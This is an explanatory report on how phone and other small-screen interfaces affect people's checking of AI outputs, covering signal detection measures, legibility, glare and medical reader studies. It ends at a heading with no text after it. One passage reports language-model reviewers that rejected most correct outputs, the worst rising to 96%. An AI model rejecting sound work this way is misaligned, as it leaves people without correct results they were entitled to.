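# How Screens and Interfaces Affect People's Checking of AI Outputs on Phones and Other Small Devices

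## What checking an AI output on a phone involves

Checking an AI output means examining it to decide whether to accept, reject or correct it. Many people now do this on phones, tablets and watches, where the screen shows a fraction of what a desktop monitor shows and people use a finger instead of a mouse. Evidence on the subject comes from vision science, medical research, psychology and human–computer interaction. The main question is whether a small screen makes people worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones, or just more willing to accept any output.

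A person might ask an AI assistant on a phone for the usual starting dose of the blood pressure drug labetalol. The answer reads smoothly and gives 500 mg twice a day, with a small link to a source underneath. The correct figure is 100 mg. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) showed US adults a wrong answer much like this one as a smartphone screenshot. Each of the 5,151 participants saw one answer, right or wrong, about gardening, mechanics or medicine for at least 30 seconds. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong ones at 3.63, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones from the text alone. Everyone saw the phone format, so the study doesn't show how much the screen affected the ratings.

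### The steps of checking

The person with the labetalol answer has to notice that the figure may be wrong, reach the evidence, compare it with the answer, decide what to do, and correct the figure if necessary. A small screen could interfere with any of these steps, though in different ways.

To notice a wrong figure, a person must see it and have some reason to doubt it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, similarly distinguishes between cues being accessible and observable and a person being able to detect them. The screen mostly affects whether the person can see the figure. The digits must take up enough visual angle (the angle an object fills at the eye) and the display must have enough luminance (the light it sends toward the viewer) for the person to read them. Any detail that could reveal the error must also be in view. The wrong labetalol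 answer went on to mention doses of up to 7,400 mg a day, which might strike a reader as odd even if 500 mg did not, but on a phone a later sentence can be below the edge of the screen until the reader scrolls. Even a good display does not help a reader who has no idea what a normal dose is. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults, and 11% of those who gave a usable answer about checking said they check when a result looks suspicious. As the researchers point out, suspicion does not prompt people to check errors they do not spot.

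To see the evidence, a person has to tap the link and wait for a page, which on a phone often covers the answer. This effort can discourage checking. One person interviewed by Warren and colleagues said they would probably skip the sources when in a rush, and a respondent told Kelley and colleagues that the point of using AI was to be quick and that checking adds a step. Few people look at sources even when they are provided. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports that rates of hovering over references and of clicking on them both stayed below 25%. Hovering was more common than clicking, but it has no direct equivalent on a touchscreen.

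Comparing is easier when the answer and the source stand side by side. A phone usually shows one and then the other, so the reader has to carry "500 mg twice a day" in memory while searching a page that may list starting, maintenance and maximum doses. It is quite possible to open the right page and still miss the error. For this reason Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of how people handle false AI answers, distinguish attempted from successful verification. An experiment by Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, illustrates the difference. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that gave each of them three wrong answers, and they were free to search the web. Visiting more ordinary web pages did not predict higher accuracy. (The questions were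 hard to look up, partly because online sources conflicted, so the result may be less gloomy for something like a drug dose.)

The person then has to decide whether to use the output, with or without evidence. Someone who never opened the link still either uses the 500 mg figure or doesn't. People can err by accepting a wrong output, called over-reliance, or by rejecting a right one, called under-reliance. Yazan and colleagues found both. Participants who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, which is consistent with trust making people accept both right and wrong answers.

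Correcting an error may only require using the right number, such as 100, instead of the AI's 500. If the error is in a message that the AI drafted, the person has to place the cursor between two digits with a thumb. When an AI agent proposes an action, the person may get only an approval prompt, which asks them to allow or refuse it. If correcting is tedious enough, some people will accept an error they have noticed, and a researcher who records only the final output will count it as one they missed.

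### Sensitivity and criterion

If phone users in a study caught fewer wrong answers than PC users, they might have been less able to tell wrong answers from right ones, or they might have been just as able but wanted stronger grounds before rejecting an answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to the perception of faint signals, separates these two explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses it to analyze how people detect inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

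The theory treats each output as giving the reviewer a certain amount of suspicion. Wrong outputs produce more of it on average, but the two groups overlap: some wrong answers look fine and some right ones look odd. The reviewer rejects every output whose suspicion exceeds some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person tells wrong outputs from right ones, whatever their general readiness to accept. The criterion, written c, describes how ready a person is to reject an output, whatever their ability to tell wrong from right. The formulas are:

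d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of wrong outputs that the person rejects, and F is the share of right outputs they reject. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(10%) is about −1.28. A d′ of zero means that the person cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones. A positive c means that they lean toward accepting outputs, a negative c means that they lean toward rejecting them, and a c of zero means that they lean neither way. The rate of over-reliance is 1 − H, and the rate of under-reliance is F.

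Take 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and three reviewers.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Right answers rejected (of 80) | d′ | c | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 (60%) | 8 (10%) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 84 |
| B | 8 (40%) | about 3 (4%) | 1.5 | 1.0 | about 85 |
| C | 8 (40%) | 8 (10%) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 80 |

For A, d′ is 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5, and c is −½(0.25 − 1.28), or about 0.5. For B, z(40%) is −0.25 and z(4%) is −1.75, so d′ is also 1.5 but c is 1.0. A and B are equally good at telling wrong answers from right ones, and B catches four fewer errors only because B accepts answers more readily. The number of correct decisions doesn't show this. It is even slightly higher for B, because most of the answers are right and B rarely rejects those. C catches as many errors as B but is worse at telling wrong answers from right ones.

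The remedy depends on whether phone users resemble B or C. If they resemble B, encouraging stricter standards could help them catch the errors they miss, though they would also reject more right answers. If they resemble C, stricter standards alone will not restore their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They need better evidence, such as more legible text or the relevant passage of the source next to the claim. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes a similar problem in industry, where quality-control inspectors often detect fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. This is usually because their readiness to reject items changes, and remedies aimed at that change would fail if the inspectors' sensitivity were declining instead.

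Interfaces may shift the criterion by themselves. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a theme, some of them with simulated AI help that was right 70% of the time. People who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was present than people without AI help, but accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. The experiment varied the form of the advice, not the screen, so it is only an analogy for phones. Still, a phone study that counted only correct decisions could miss a similar shift.

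Counting only the errors that people catch is no better. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts the rejection of a wrong output as a hit, as this report does, but its reviewers were language models, not people. On average, these models caught at least 99% of the planted errors, however elaborate the account of the work given with the answer. But the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of right answers to rejecting 96%. Any test of checking therefore has to include right outputs as well as wrong ones.

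The measures have weaknesses. The formulas assume that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for wrong and right outputs, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal spread especially doubtful. When the spreads differ, d′ changes with the criterion. Small samples are a more ordinary problem. If A had caught 10 of the 20 wrong answers instead of 12, A's d′ would have been 1.3. A single step of checking may also affect both numbers. A person who doesn't open the source has less evidence, which lowers d′, and the hurry that led them to skip it may also raise c.

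### What "using a phone" mixes together

A comparison of phone users with PC users bundles together the display, the layout, the surroundings and the people.

The display is the physical screen, including its size, resolution, luminance and touch input. A device effect is a difference that the hardware causes when the content stays the same. The layout is how an app or page arranges information, such as how much appears on the first page or whether opening a source hides the answer. A layout effect is a difference that this arrangement causes. Small screens make some layouts more likely, but designers still have choices. In interviews by Warren and colleagues, people who looked at mock-ups of a phone chat tended to prefer sources that drop down within the conversation to sources in pop-ups, and they liked excerpts that showed which passage supported a claim. Designers can provide both features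 without a bigger phone.

People may check AI outputs on a phone in sunlight, while walking, between interruptions or on a weak connection. *Systematic Literature Review of Automation and Artificial Intelligence in Usability Issue Detection* (2025) lists distracting or stressful conditions, varied displays and touch controls among the particular challenges of mobile devices. Surroundings can cause more trouble for someone using a laptop on a crowded train than for someone using a phone at a kitchen table. In the survey behind *Alignment Debt* (2025), people with poor connections checked AI outputs slightly less than others, perhaps because checking uses the network again, but the association was too weak to mean much. If the connection does have an effect, a larger screen would not remove it.

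Self-selection bias can also arise when people choose their own device, because the phone and PC groups then differ in other ways. This is a serious problem here because checking habits vary so much from person to person. Yazan and colleagues used a Chrome extension to record web visits and found that 82 of their 199 participants opened non-AI sources for all six questions, while 63 opened none for any question. Participants with low trust in chatbots were more likely to open non-AI sources, but whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference. If people who habitually don't check also prefer phones, phone users will check less even if the screen has no effect.

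The group of people who use AI on phones is changing fast. About 110 million people in the United States, more than half of the country's chatbot users, use AI only through mobile apps, up from 13 million at the start of 2024, according to *State of Mobile 2026 report shows AI chatbot search and assistant growth* (2026). ChatGPT's app reached one billion monthly users worldwide in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026). But AI assistants still reached a larger share of desktop users (36%) than of mobile users (23%) in the first quarter of 2026, according to data from the audience-measurement firm Comscore reported in TV Technology's *Comscore’s New AI Intelligence Report Shows Massive Growth for Claude* (2026). A phone-versus-PC comparison from early 2024 drew its phone group from a much smaller and probably more unusual set of people than those who use AI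 on phones today.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

A direct test of whether screen size affects checking would randomly assign people to a small or large screen, show them right and wrong AI outputs, and record which ones they reject. Very few experiments have done this, so most of the evidence comes from studies of related tasks.

Vision science and display measurements can show whether a person could read a digit at a given size and brightness, but not whether anyone would look at it. Medical reader studies can show the same image on a phone and on a workstation and compare the readings with a known diagnosis, but their readers are professionals searching for something wrong, unlike someone who just wants to know a dose. Laboratory experiments can change the device while keeping the layout constant, or change the layout while keeping the device constant. Web comparisons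 of phone and PC users have large samples and realistic conditions, but they are fully exposed to self-selection because people choose which device to use.

Experiments on over-reliance vary whether the AI is right but seldom vary the screen. Nearly all the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed recorded whether people relied on an answer, but few directly measured whether people had doubted or checked it. So an experiment could find that phone users accept more wrong answers and still might not show which step of checking had failed. Usage records show which sources people open, but often not whether the answer was right.

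Surveys are the weakest guide to behavior. Of those who answered the checking question from Kelley and colleagues, 75% said they check AI output at least sometimes. In a separate survey of 1,000 US users by Warren and colleagues, about 95% did, though only 14 people said they always check. "Sometimes" can mean one answer in fifty, so these figures are compatible with the low rates of hovering and clicking that researchers observe. They are little help in predicting what the person with the labetalol answer will do next.

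## What the eye can resolve on a handheld screen

A person has to be able to read a dose in order to notice that it is wrong. None of the experiments below involved AI outputs, so their results apply only to the first steps of checking. The results suggest that modern phones are sharp enough for almost everyone. The usual limit is how much a phone can show at once, and in bright light contrast is also a problem.

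### Visual angle and sharpness

The visual angle θ that an object fills depends on its size s and its distance d from the eye:

θ = 2·arctan(s/2d)

A fingernail 1 cm wide fills about one degree of the visual field at arm's length. On a phone held 35 cm from the eye, one degree covers 6.1 mm of the screen. A phone with 460 pixels per inch fits about 110 pixels into that width, or 110 pixels per degree. Pixels per degree is a better measure of sharpness than pixels per inch because it accounts for viewing distance.

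Display makers have commonly treated 60 pixels per degree as the limit of normal vision. The figure comes from the eye chart, on which a person with 20/20 vision can make out details one minute of arc (a sixtieth of a degree) across. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025) found in *Resolution limit of the eye* that this is too low. They slid a monitor along a rail to vary its resolution smoothly, while 18 observers tried to tell which of two intervals contained a fine striped pattern. The average limit for black-and-white patterns was 94 pixels per degree, and some people reached 120. The phone's resolution is therefore above the average observer's limit but slightly below that of the best. Most of the observers were students or members of the research group, with an average age of about 25, so the limit for the general population is probably lower.

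That limit, the point where extra pixels stop making a visible difference, is also much stricter than reading requires. *Unresolvable Pixels Contribute to Character Legibility* cites earlier work on reading speed in which about seven dots per letter height were enough for letters a quarter of a degree tall. A typical lower-case letter on the phone above is about 29 pixels tall.

A desktop monitor is usually less sharp than a phone but fills far more of the user's field of view. The monitor in this comparison is a common 27-inch model with 2,560 pixels across.

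| | Phone at 35 cm | Monitor at 65 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Width of screen | 65 mm | 598 mm |
| Pixels per inch | 460 | 109 |
| Pixels per degree | about 110 | about 49 |
| Width as a visual angle | about 11° | about 49° |

Many people hold their phones closer, which makes the screen fill more of their view. In *Changes in Distance Ocular Deviation After Smartphone Viewing in Young Adults*, the average viewing distance was 24.7 cm. At that distance, the same phone covers about 15° and still has 78 pixels per degree. *Acute acquired comitant esotropia in the smartphone era*, a review of research on a type of squint, cites distances of roughly 13 to 33 cm for people sitting and 10 to 21 cm for people lying down. But even at 15 cm, which is too close for many older eyes to focus, the phone would cover only about half the angle the monitor does.

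### Letter size and line length

The text sizes people choose on their phones are small but mostly adequate. Boccardo, Gurioli and Grasso (2023), in *Viewing distance and character size in the use of smartphones*, measured how 217 people read a text message sent to their own phones. Those under 40 held the phone an average of 33.4 cm away and those over 40 held it 39.7 cm away, because the eye loses its ability to focus on near objects in middle age. The older group used slightly larger letters, so the visual angle was about the same in both groups. A lower-case letter such as "o" filled 17 minutes of arc on average. About 77% of participants read letters smaller than 20 minutes of arc, while a US standard for computer workstations recommends a minimum of 22 to 30.

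People can still read easily when text falls short of that standard. Atilgan, Xiong and Legge (2020), in *Reconciling print-size and display-size constraints on reading*, report that people with normal vision read more slowly when print is smaller than about 0.2 degrees, or 12 minutes of arc. In the Italian study, the average phone user's text was comfortably above this size, but the smallest letters, at just under 10 minutes, were below it.

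Short lines also have little effect on reading speed. Atilgan and colleagues had 30 students read fairy tales for a minute at a time in areas of a monitor sized to match a laptop, a tablet and an iPhone 6 turned sideways. The students needed only about 13 characters per line to reach 80% of their top speed, which was close to 300 words per minute in all three formats. An upright phone normally fits 30 or more characters on a line. Even a smartwatch display could fit 13 legible characters on a line if it were 1.7 cm wide and 40 cm from the eye.

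The results were very different for people who needed large print. When the students wore goggles that blurred their vision to about 20/135, their best speed in the phone format was 47.5% below their top speed, compared with 15.9% for the laptop and 20.1% for the tablet. When the letters were large enough to read, too few fit on each line. The students sat 60 cm from the screen, much farther than people hold a phone, so the experiment probably exaggerates the loss. Ten people with low vision sat at 40 cm and lost 20.7% of their top speed in the phone format and 7.6% in the laptop format. Some of them could do better by moving closer. According to Atilgan and colleagues, someone at the US threshold for legal blindness needs a display 11 cm wide at 40 cm, but only 4.2 cm wide at 15 cm.

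Larger letters leave less text in view for people with ordinary eyesight too. Doubling the letter size halves both the characters per line and the number of lines, so only a quarter of the text fits on the screen. Boccardo and colleagues found that people over 40 used larger letters but did not have larger phones. An older person reading the labetalol answer is therefore more likely to have the implausible maximum dose out of view when they read the wrong starting dose. No agreed letter size settles this trade-off. *How to design font size for older adults*, a systematic review, lists recommendations for handheld devices from 8 to 18 points, and a size in points means little without a viewing distance.

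### What a larger screen adds

People looking at the middle of a monitor cannot read the text at its edges. While the eye rests on one spot, a reader picks up useful information from three or four characters to the left and about 15 to the right, almost regardless of print size. Vision also becomes coarser away from the point of gaze. Ashraf and colleagues found that the resolution limit for black-and-white patterns fell by a factor of 2.3, to roughly 40 pixels per degree, at 10 degrees from the center of vision.

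On a 27-inch monitor, a reader can look from an answer to its source and back with two eye movements, each taking a fraction of a second. Peripheral vision is coarse, but it is good enough to show a table on the right or a warning at the bottom. On a phone, the reader has to scroll or tap to reach anything off the screen, and peripheral vision gives no hint that it is there. Content is off the screen far more often on a phone, because an upright phone 140 mm tall fills only about a sixth of the area that the monitor fills in the visual field.

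Eye measurements show that phone users have to do more to see the same material, but they don't measure how often people miss a telling detail or forget a figure as a result.

### Shrinking an image and zooming back in

Images lose more detail than text on a small screen because text can wrap onto new lines while an image has to shrink. Suppose a user wants to check an AI assistant's summary of a chart against the chart itself, which is 3,000 pixels wide. The phone in the example is about 1,180 pixels wide, so it has to merge about two and a half pixels into one in each direction, which discards about 85% of the chart's pixels. If the software averages neighboring pixels, a line one pixel thick keeps only about 40% of its contrast, and a minus sign or decimal point can become much fainter.

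A label 20 pixels tall in the original chart would be 0.43 mm tall on the phone, or about 4 minutes of arc at 35 cm. The letters on the 20/20 line of an eye chart fill 5 minutes, so most people could not read the label reliably. If the chart filled the width of the 27-inch monitor, the label would be 4 mm tall and fill about 21 minutes.

Measurements of the display itself do not capture the detail lost when a large image is shrunk to fit the screen. In *Image Quality Characteristics of Handheld Display Devices for Medical Imaging*, Yamazaki, Liu and colleagues (2013) found that handheld screens matched or beat medical workstation displays in sharpness, but they cautioned that their measurements left out the effects of shrinking large images. Smoothing can hide the jagged artifacts that shrinking causes, but it does not restore the lost detail.

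Zooming in makes the label readable again. At full resolution, with one chart pixel per screen pixel, the label would fill about 11 minutes of arc, still slightly below the size at which reading slows down. To match the monitor, the user would have to magnify the fitted view about five times, and then only a fifth of the chart's width would be visible. To compare a bar on the left with one on the right, they would have to pan between them and remember the first value.

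Medical software has long faced a trade-off between overview and detail. Krupinski (2014), in *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology*, explains that image viewers normally show the whole image first, then let the reader zoom and pan. Experts take in a lot of diagnostic information in the first quarter of a second, and this overview guides where they look next. In one eye-tracking study Krupinski describes, cell specialists looked at about 65% of a slide at low magnification and focused on much more specific details as they zoomed in. Someone checking a chart is less likely to notice a problem elsewhere if they view it only in close-up, and may miss details if they never zoom. Yamazaki and colleagues summarize an early test of tablets for brain scans, which found the tablets inferior to a diagnostic monitor only when zoom was off.

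### Contrast under ambient light

A screen reflects some of the light that falls on it. The reflected light adds the same luminance to black letters and to the white page behind them, which brings the two closer together in relative terms. The contrast ratio is:

CR = (Lmax + Lr)/(Lmin + Lr)

Lmax is the luminance of white on the screen, Lmin is the luminance of black, and Lr is the reflected luminance. If the screen scatters light evenly in all directions, then:

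Lr = R·E/π

R is the diffuse reflectance, the share of incoming light that the screen scatters back. E is the illuminance, the amount of light falling on the screen, in lux. A well-lit office has about 500 lux.

The figures in this table are illustrative. They are based on the assumption that the screen has a diffuse reflectance of 1%, a contrast ratio of 1,200:1 in the dark, and a black level that falls in proportion to its brightness when the user dims it.

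| Light on the screen | White at 600 cd/m² | Dimmed to 100 cd/m² |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | 1,200:1 | 1,200:1 |
| Medical reading room (40 lux) | about 960:1 | about 480:1 |
| Office (500 lux) | about 290:1 | about 60:1 |
| Bright shade outdoors (10,000 lux) | about 20:1 | about 4:1 |
| Direct sun (100,000 lux) | about 3:1 | about 1.3:1 |

At 10,000 lux, the reflected luminance, Lr, is about 32 cd/m². This gives the brighter screen a contrast ratio of 632 to 32.5 and the dimmed one a ratio of 132 to 32.

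The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a widely used standard for readable web pages, require a contrast ratio of at least 4.5:1 for normal text. The bright screen in the shade easily passes with black text on white. The dimmed screen fails even with black text, and contrast is lower still for the gray text that many apps use for links and notes. At 10,000 lux, a gray that just meets the guideline on a white page would stay close to 4.5:1 on the bright screen, because the guideline's formula already allows for reflected light equal to 5% of white. On the dimmed screen, its contrast would fall to about 2.6:1.

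Most phones raise their brightness automatically in strong light, which helps a great deal. *Perceived contrast on displays with different luminance ranges* notes that several studies that found ambient light harmful never raised the display's maximum luminance to compensate. Automatic brightness has a limit, though, and people who have dimmed the screen to save the battery may not benefit. The issue is minor indoors. *Development and Validation of a Lighting Facility* describes a test of everyday tasks in which lighting clearly affected how well adults did with printed material but not with digital screens.

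### Bench measurements of handheld displays

Yamazaki and colleagues, most of them at the US Food and Drug Administration, measured eight handheld devices released between 2010 and 2012, along with two workstation displays for medical diagnosis. They measured the handhelds at full brightness in a laboratory with black walls.

White luminance ranged from 259 to 479 cd/m² on the handhelds, compared with 271 and 595 on the workstation displays. In the dark, the handhelds' contrast ratios ranged from 566:1 to 1,962:1, all higher than the workstations' 258:1 and 395:1. Two phones with OLED screens, whose pixels emit their own light, had the highest contrast because their blacks were so dark. The handhelds also had about a tenth as much visual noise (unwanted variation in brightness across the screen) as the workstations.

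Reflectance changed this ranking. The Nexus One, an OLED phone from 2010, had a contrast ratio of 1,886:1 in the dark, but it scattered back about 20% of the light that fell on it. The formula gives it a contrast ratio of about 9:1 in an office with 500 lux and 1.4:1 at 10,000 lux. The Galaxy S, another OLED phone from the same year, had almost the same contrast in the dark but reflected about as little light as the workstation displays.

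Handhelds also differed in how they rendered shades of gray. Medical displays follow a standard that makes equal steps in gray level look equal to the eye. The workstation displays stayed within 30% of the standard, but every handheld exceeded that margin for at least some shades. This could matter to someone checking an AI's description of a scan or a dim photograph, because a faint shadow might be visible on one phone and not on another, though it hardly matters for black text. Even devices of the same model can differ significantly in luminance, according to Krupinski.

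All these devices are now very old, and their specific numbers are out of date. *Seeing Your Screen Outside* (Nikitenko, Flatla and colleagues, 2026) reports that current phones reach about 500 to 2,000 cd/m². The finding that brightness varies among devices is more durable, so results from one flagship phone at full brightness may not apply well to cheap, old or dimmed phones.

### How well people read in different conditions

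The contrast formula describes the light that leaves the screen, but the brightness of the phone's surroundings also affects what a person sees. Nikitenko and colleagues tested this with 36 people who looked at a phone-sized part of a tablet screen through an opening in a lit box. The screen's white was fixed at about 550 cd/m², and the surface around it was at 35, 550 or 2,000 cd/m², with 12 people in each condition. Participants looked for the gap in a letter C slightly different in shade from its background, and the researchers recorded the smallest difference each person could detect.

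For a near-white shade, that difference grew from about 5 units of lightness in the dimmest surroundings to about 8 in the brightest. Reflection can explain little of this increase, because the shade's measured luminance rose only from 525 to 539 cd/m². More likely, bright surroundings make pale shades on the screen look darker and more alike. Results differed most clearly between the dimmest and brightest conditions, and often did not differ significantly between neighboring ones. Real surroundings can be much brighter than those tested. The researchers measured 5,600 cd/m² on a sunlit concrete building. They conclude that light gray text on white is especially likely to become hard to read outdoors, and they criticize the 4.5:1 contrast guideline for ignoring the surroundings.

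Okumura and Okajima (2026), in *Visual Perception of Mobile Displays*, separated the light falling on a phone's screen from the light behind the phone and the light around the user. All three affected how people rated black text on a white screen, but light falling on the screen had the strongest effect on readability. This is compatible with the results of Nikitenko and colleagues, who kept reflections small and tested faint differences between shades, because black text has more contrast than readers need until reflections reduce it.

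*The Effect of Ambient Illumination on Handheld Display Image Quality* (Liu, Zafar and Badano, 2014) gives a rough idea of when lighting starts to interfere with reading characters. Three men aged 18 to 25 tried to identify four characters hidden in visual noise on two handheld devices, at light levels from 0.01 to 31,633 lux. According to Health Imaging, the resulting advice to radiologists was to stay below 1,000 lux. That figure is closer to a rule of thumb than a threshold because the study had only three young observers. Ordinary text is also much easier to read than characters in noise.

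Dark mode, which shows light text on a dark background, has mixed effects. Research on digital displays has generally found dark text on a light background more legible, and *Effects of ambient illumination, contrast polarity, and letter size on text legibility* (2017) relates this advantage to the extra light a bright background gives off. Ashraf and colleagues tested text with 12 observers and found that the resolution limit was close to the one for striped patterns in both modes. So dark mode does not seem to stop people from seeing fine detail when they have time to look, and any disadvantage is more likely to appear in quick glances. Dark mode may also be more comfortable. Participants in *Effects of Screen Color Mode and Color Temperature on Visual Fatigue* (2025) had less visual fatigue with it at both 450 and 3 lux. A person could therefore prefer the mode in which they read slightly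 less well.

In *Age-related differences in the legibility of degraded text*, older and younger participants judged whether strings of letters were real words. Both groups were highly accurate with clear text, though the older group was slower. Blur and visual noise impaired the older group's performance more. Most of the other experiments tested people in their twenties, so they probably underestimate how much glare, small letters and low contrast affect older users.

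In all these tasks, the participants knew what to look for, and the screen contained everything they needed to answer. Checking an AI output also requires some idea of what the right answer would be. Legibility experiments can therefore identify conditions in which checking is bound to fail, but they cannot show that it will succeed when the text is legible. They also don't show how people respond to text they can barely read. Poor legibility should lower sensitivity, but the criterion could move either way, because some people might distrust what they cannot make out, while others might approve it to avoid the effort. Whether people understand legible text equally well on a phone and a larger screen is a separate question.

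### A contrast test on the screen

Since lighting, devices and eyesight all vary, one solution is to test the user on the spot. Mobile MIM, an app for viewing medical images, does this with a contrast test. It shows a small patch in a slightly different shade from the rest of the screen, and the user has to find and tap it. If they can, the lighting is not preventing them from seeing subtle differences. Krupinski notes that the FDA cleared the app only for use when no workstation is available.

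The test has an advantage over a light sensor because it checks everything from the display to the person's eyes. An AI app could use a similar test before asking someone in bright sunlight to approve an action that depends on a photograph or a faint detail in a chart. For ordinary text, it would be simpler to make the important words large and dark. A test before every approval would soon become tedious, and passing one would show only that the person could find a faint patch when asked to look for it.

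## Medical readers on phones, tablets and workstations

Doctors often look at scans on a phone or tablet when they have to give urgent advice away from the hospital. To test how well this works, researchers have had doctors read the same images on a handheld device and on a workstation, a computer with a display made for medical images. The doctors had to make decisions that could be wrong, so these reader studies resemble checking AI outputs more than eyesight tests do. The evidence is still indirect, because the doctors were looking for disease themselves and had no AI finding to accept or reject.

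Experienced doctors usually find large, distinct abnormalities about as well on a handheld device as on a workstation. It is less clear how well they find small or faint ones, and many of the studies were too small to rule out a loss of accuracy that would matter to patients.

### Stroke scans on phones

Much of the research concerns stroke, because strokes must be treated quickly. Doctors need to know whether a clot has blocked an artery and whether the brain is bleeding, since bleeding rules out clot-dissolving drugs.

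*A Smartphone Client-Server Teleradiology System for Primary Diagnosis of Acute Stroke* (Mitchell, Sharma and colleagues, 2011) tested the reading of CT scans on an iPhone or iPod Touch with a 3.5-inch screen. The screen had too few pixels to show a whole CT image at full resolution, so readers had to zoom and pan. One neuroradiologist read the scans on a workstation in a darkened room and again, after a two-week break, on the handheld under office lights. A colleague read them only on the handheld. The study treated the workstation readings as the correct answers. On the handheld, both doctors found all 7 brain bleeds among 112 ordinary CT scans, and 17 of the 18 blocked arteries among 65 scans made with contrast dye. Both missed the same blockage, in an artery that supplies the back of the brain.

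They had more trouble with the dense vessel sign, a slight brightness on an ordinary CT scan where a clot may be blocking an artery. The neuroradiologist who used both devices saw it on the handheld in all 18 patients who had it, but also in 4 who did not. The colleague raised no false alarms but missed 5 of the 18. Since the colleague never used the workstation, those misses may only reflect a disagreement between two doctors.

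Mitchell and colleagues attribute these errors largely to the phone app. The workstation let the reader measure an artery's density and compare it with the same artery on the other side of the head. The app didn't offer this tool, or the views from other angles that might have revealed the missed blockage. The server behind the app already supported both, and the developers later added them to the phone version. These errors are closer to layout effects than to device effects, because better software on the same small screen might have prevented them.

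Brehm, Maus and colleagues tested newer devices in *Image review on mobile devices for suspected stroke patients* (2019). A senior neuroradiologist and a resident read scans from 50 patients on an iPhone 7 Plus, a 13.3-inch tablet and a workstation, with at least 12 weeks between readings and room lighting below 100 lux. Both doctors detected all 19 blocked large arteries and all 5 bleeds on both handhelds. They were much less consistent about severe narrowing of the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain. On the phone, the senior doctor found 56% of the narrowings they had reported on the workstation, and the resident found 60% of theirs. On the tablet, the figures were 67% and 50%.

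Screen size probably doesn't explain this, because the large tablet was hardly better than the phone. Most of the narrowings the senior doctor reported were close to the cutoff for calling them severe. Each doctor's own workstation reading was treated as correct, so any change of mind counted as an error on the handheld device. Neither doctor reread the scans on the workstation, so there is no measure of how often they contradicted themselves without changing screens.

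Two studies with the same two neurologists in Tokyo measured agreement instead, using kappa (κ), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. In the earlier study, *Reliability of Smartphone for Diffusion-Weighted Imaging–Alberta Stroke Program Early Computed Tomography Scores* (Sakai, Komatsu and colleagues, 2020), the neurologists scored the extent of brain damage on MRI scans from 111 patients. Each neurologist's phone scores agreed fairly well with their own desktop scores (κ of 0.78 and 0.79). The two neurologists agreed with each other slightly less, even on the same device (0.71 on phones and 0.66 on desktops), so changing the doctor affected the scores at least as much as changing the screen.

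The same neurologists later looked for blocked arteries on MRI scans from 108 patients, first on an iPhone 7 and two weeks afterward on a desktop PC. *Using a Smartphone Application for the Accurate and Rapid Diagnosis* (Komatsu, Sakai and colleagues, 2021) reports almost perfect agreement between the devices on whether a patient had any blockage (κ of 0.94 and 0.89). Agreement was lower for the smaller arterial branches, especially for one neurologist, who reported blockages there in 45 patients on the phone and 36 on the PC. This neurologist saw a blockage only on the phone in 11 patients and only on the PC in 2. If the device made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about 2% of the time.

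That neurologist may have been readier to report a blockage on the phone, which would be a difference in criterion, or may have found real blockages there that they missed on the PC. Komatsu and colleagues had no independent diagnosis to check the readings against, so the accuracy they report is a measure of consistency.

### Aneurysms, spinal injuries and fractures

In *Tablets as an Option for Telemedicine* (2022), Can, Gebert and colleagues used a stronger reference standard. Six radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 60 CT scans made with contrast dye. Half of the patients had one, according to their original reports and a review by the head of neuroradiology, who also had access to their medical histories. Each radiologist read every scan on both a medical workstation and a 12.9-inch iPad Pro, three months apart. They detected roughly 66% to 88% of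 the aneurysms, depending on experience and device, with no significant difference between devices. The largest aneurysm in each patient averaged 4.8 mm across, so small size alone doesn't make an abnormality invisible on a tablet. However, contrast dye makes arteries stand out, so aneurysms are much easier to see.

The radiologists' impressions of the two displays did not closely match their performance. The brain specialists saw more visual noise on the tablet, and experienced radiologists from other specialties felt less confident using it, but neither group was significantly less accurate with it.

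A study of spinal emergencies found a similar result with an early iPad. Thirteen radiologists read 31 MRI scans, 13 of which showed a problem such as a compressed spinal cord. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between the iPad and an LCD monitor. The monitor was a lower grade than a radiologist's main display, so it was a fairly easy standard for the tablet to meet.

Toomey, Ryan and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnostic efficacy of handheld devices for emergency radiologic consultation*, had radiologists look for wrist fractures and brain bleeds on an iPod Touch, a pocket organizer and the sort of monitor doctors might use for emergency advice. Accuracy for brain bleeds was significantly higher on the organizer than on the monitor. No other comparison reached significance, though some came close. A pocket organizer from the 2000s is unlikely to be a better display than a monitor,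 so this result is a reason to be cautious about any single difference, whichever device it favors.

### Slower reading and faint details

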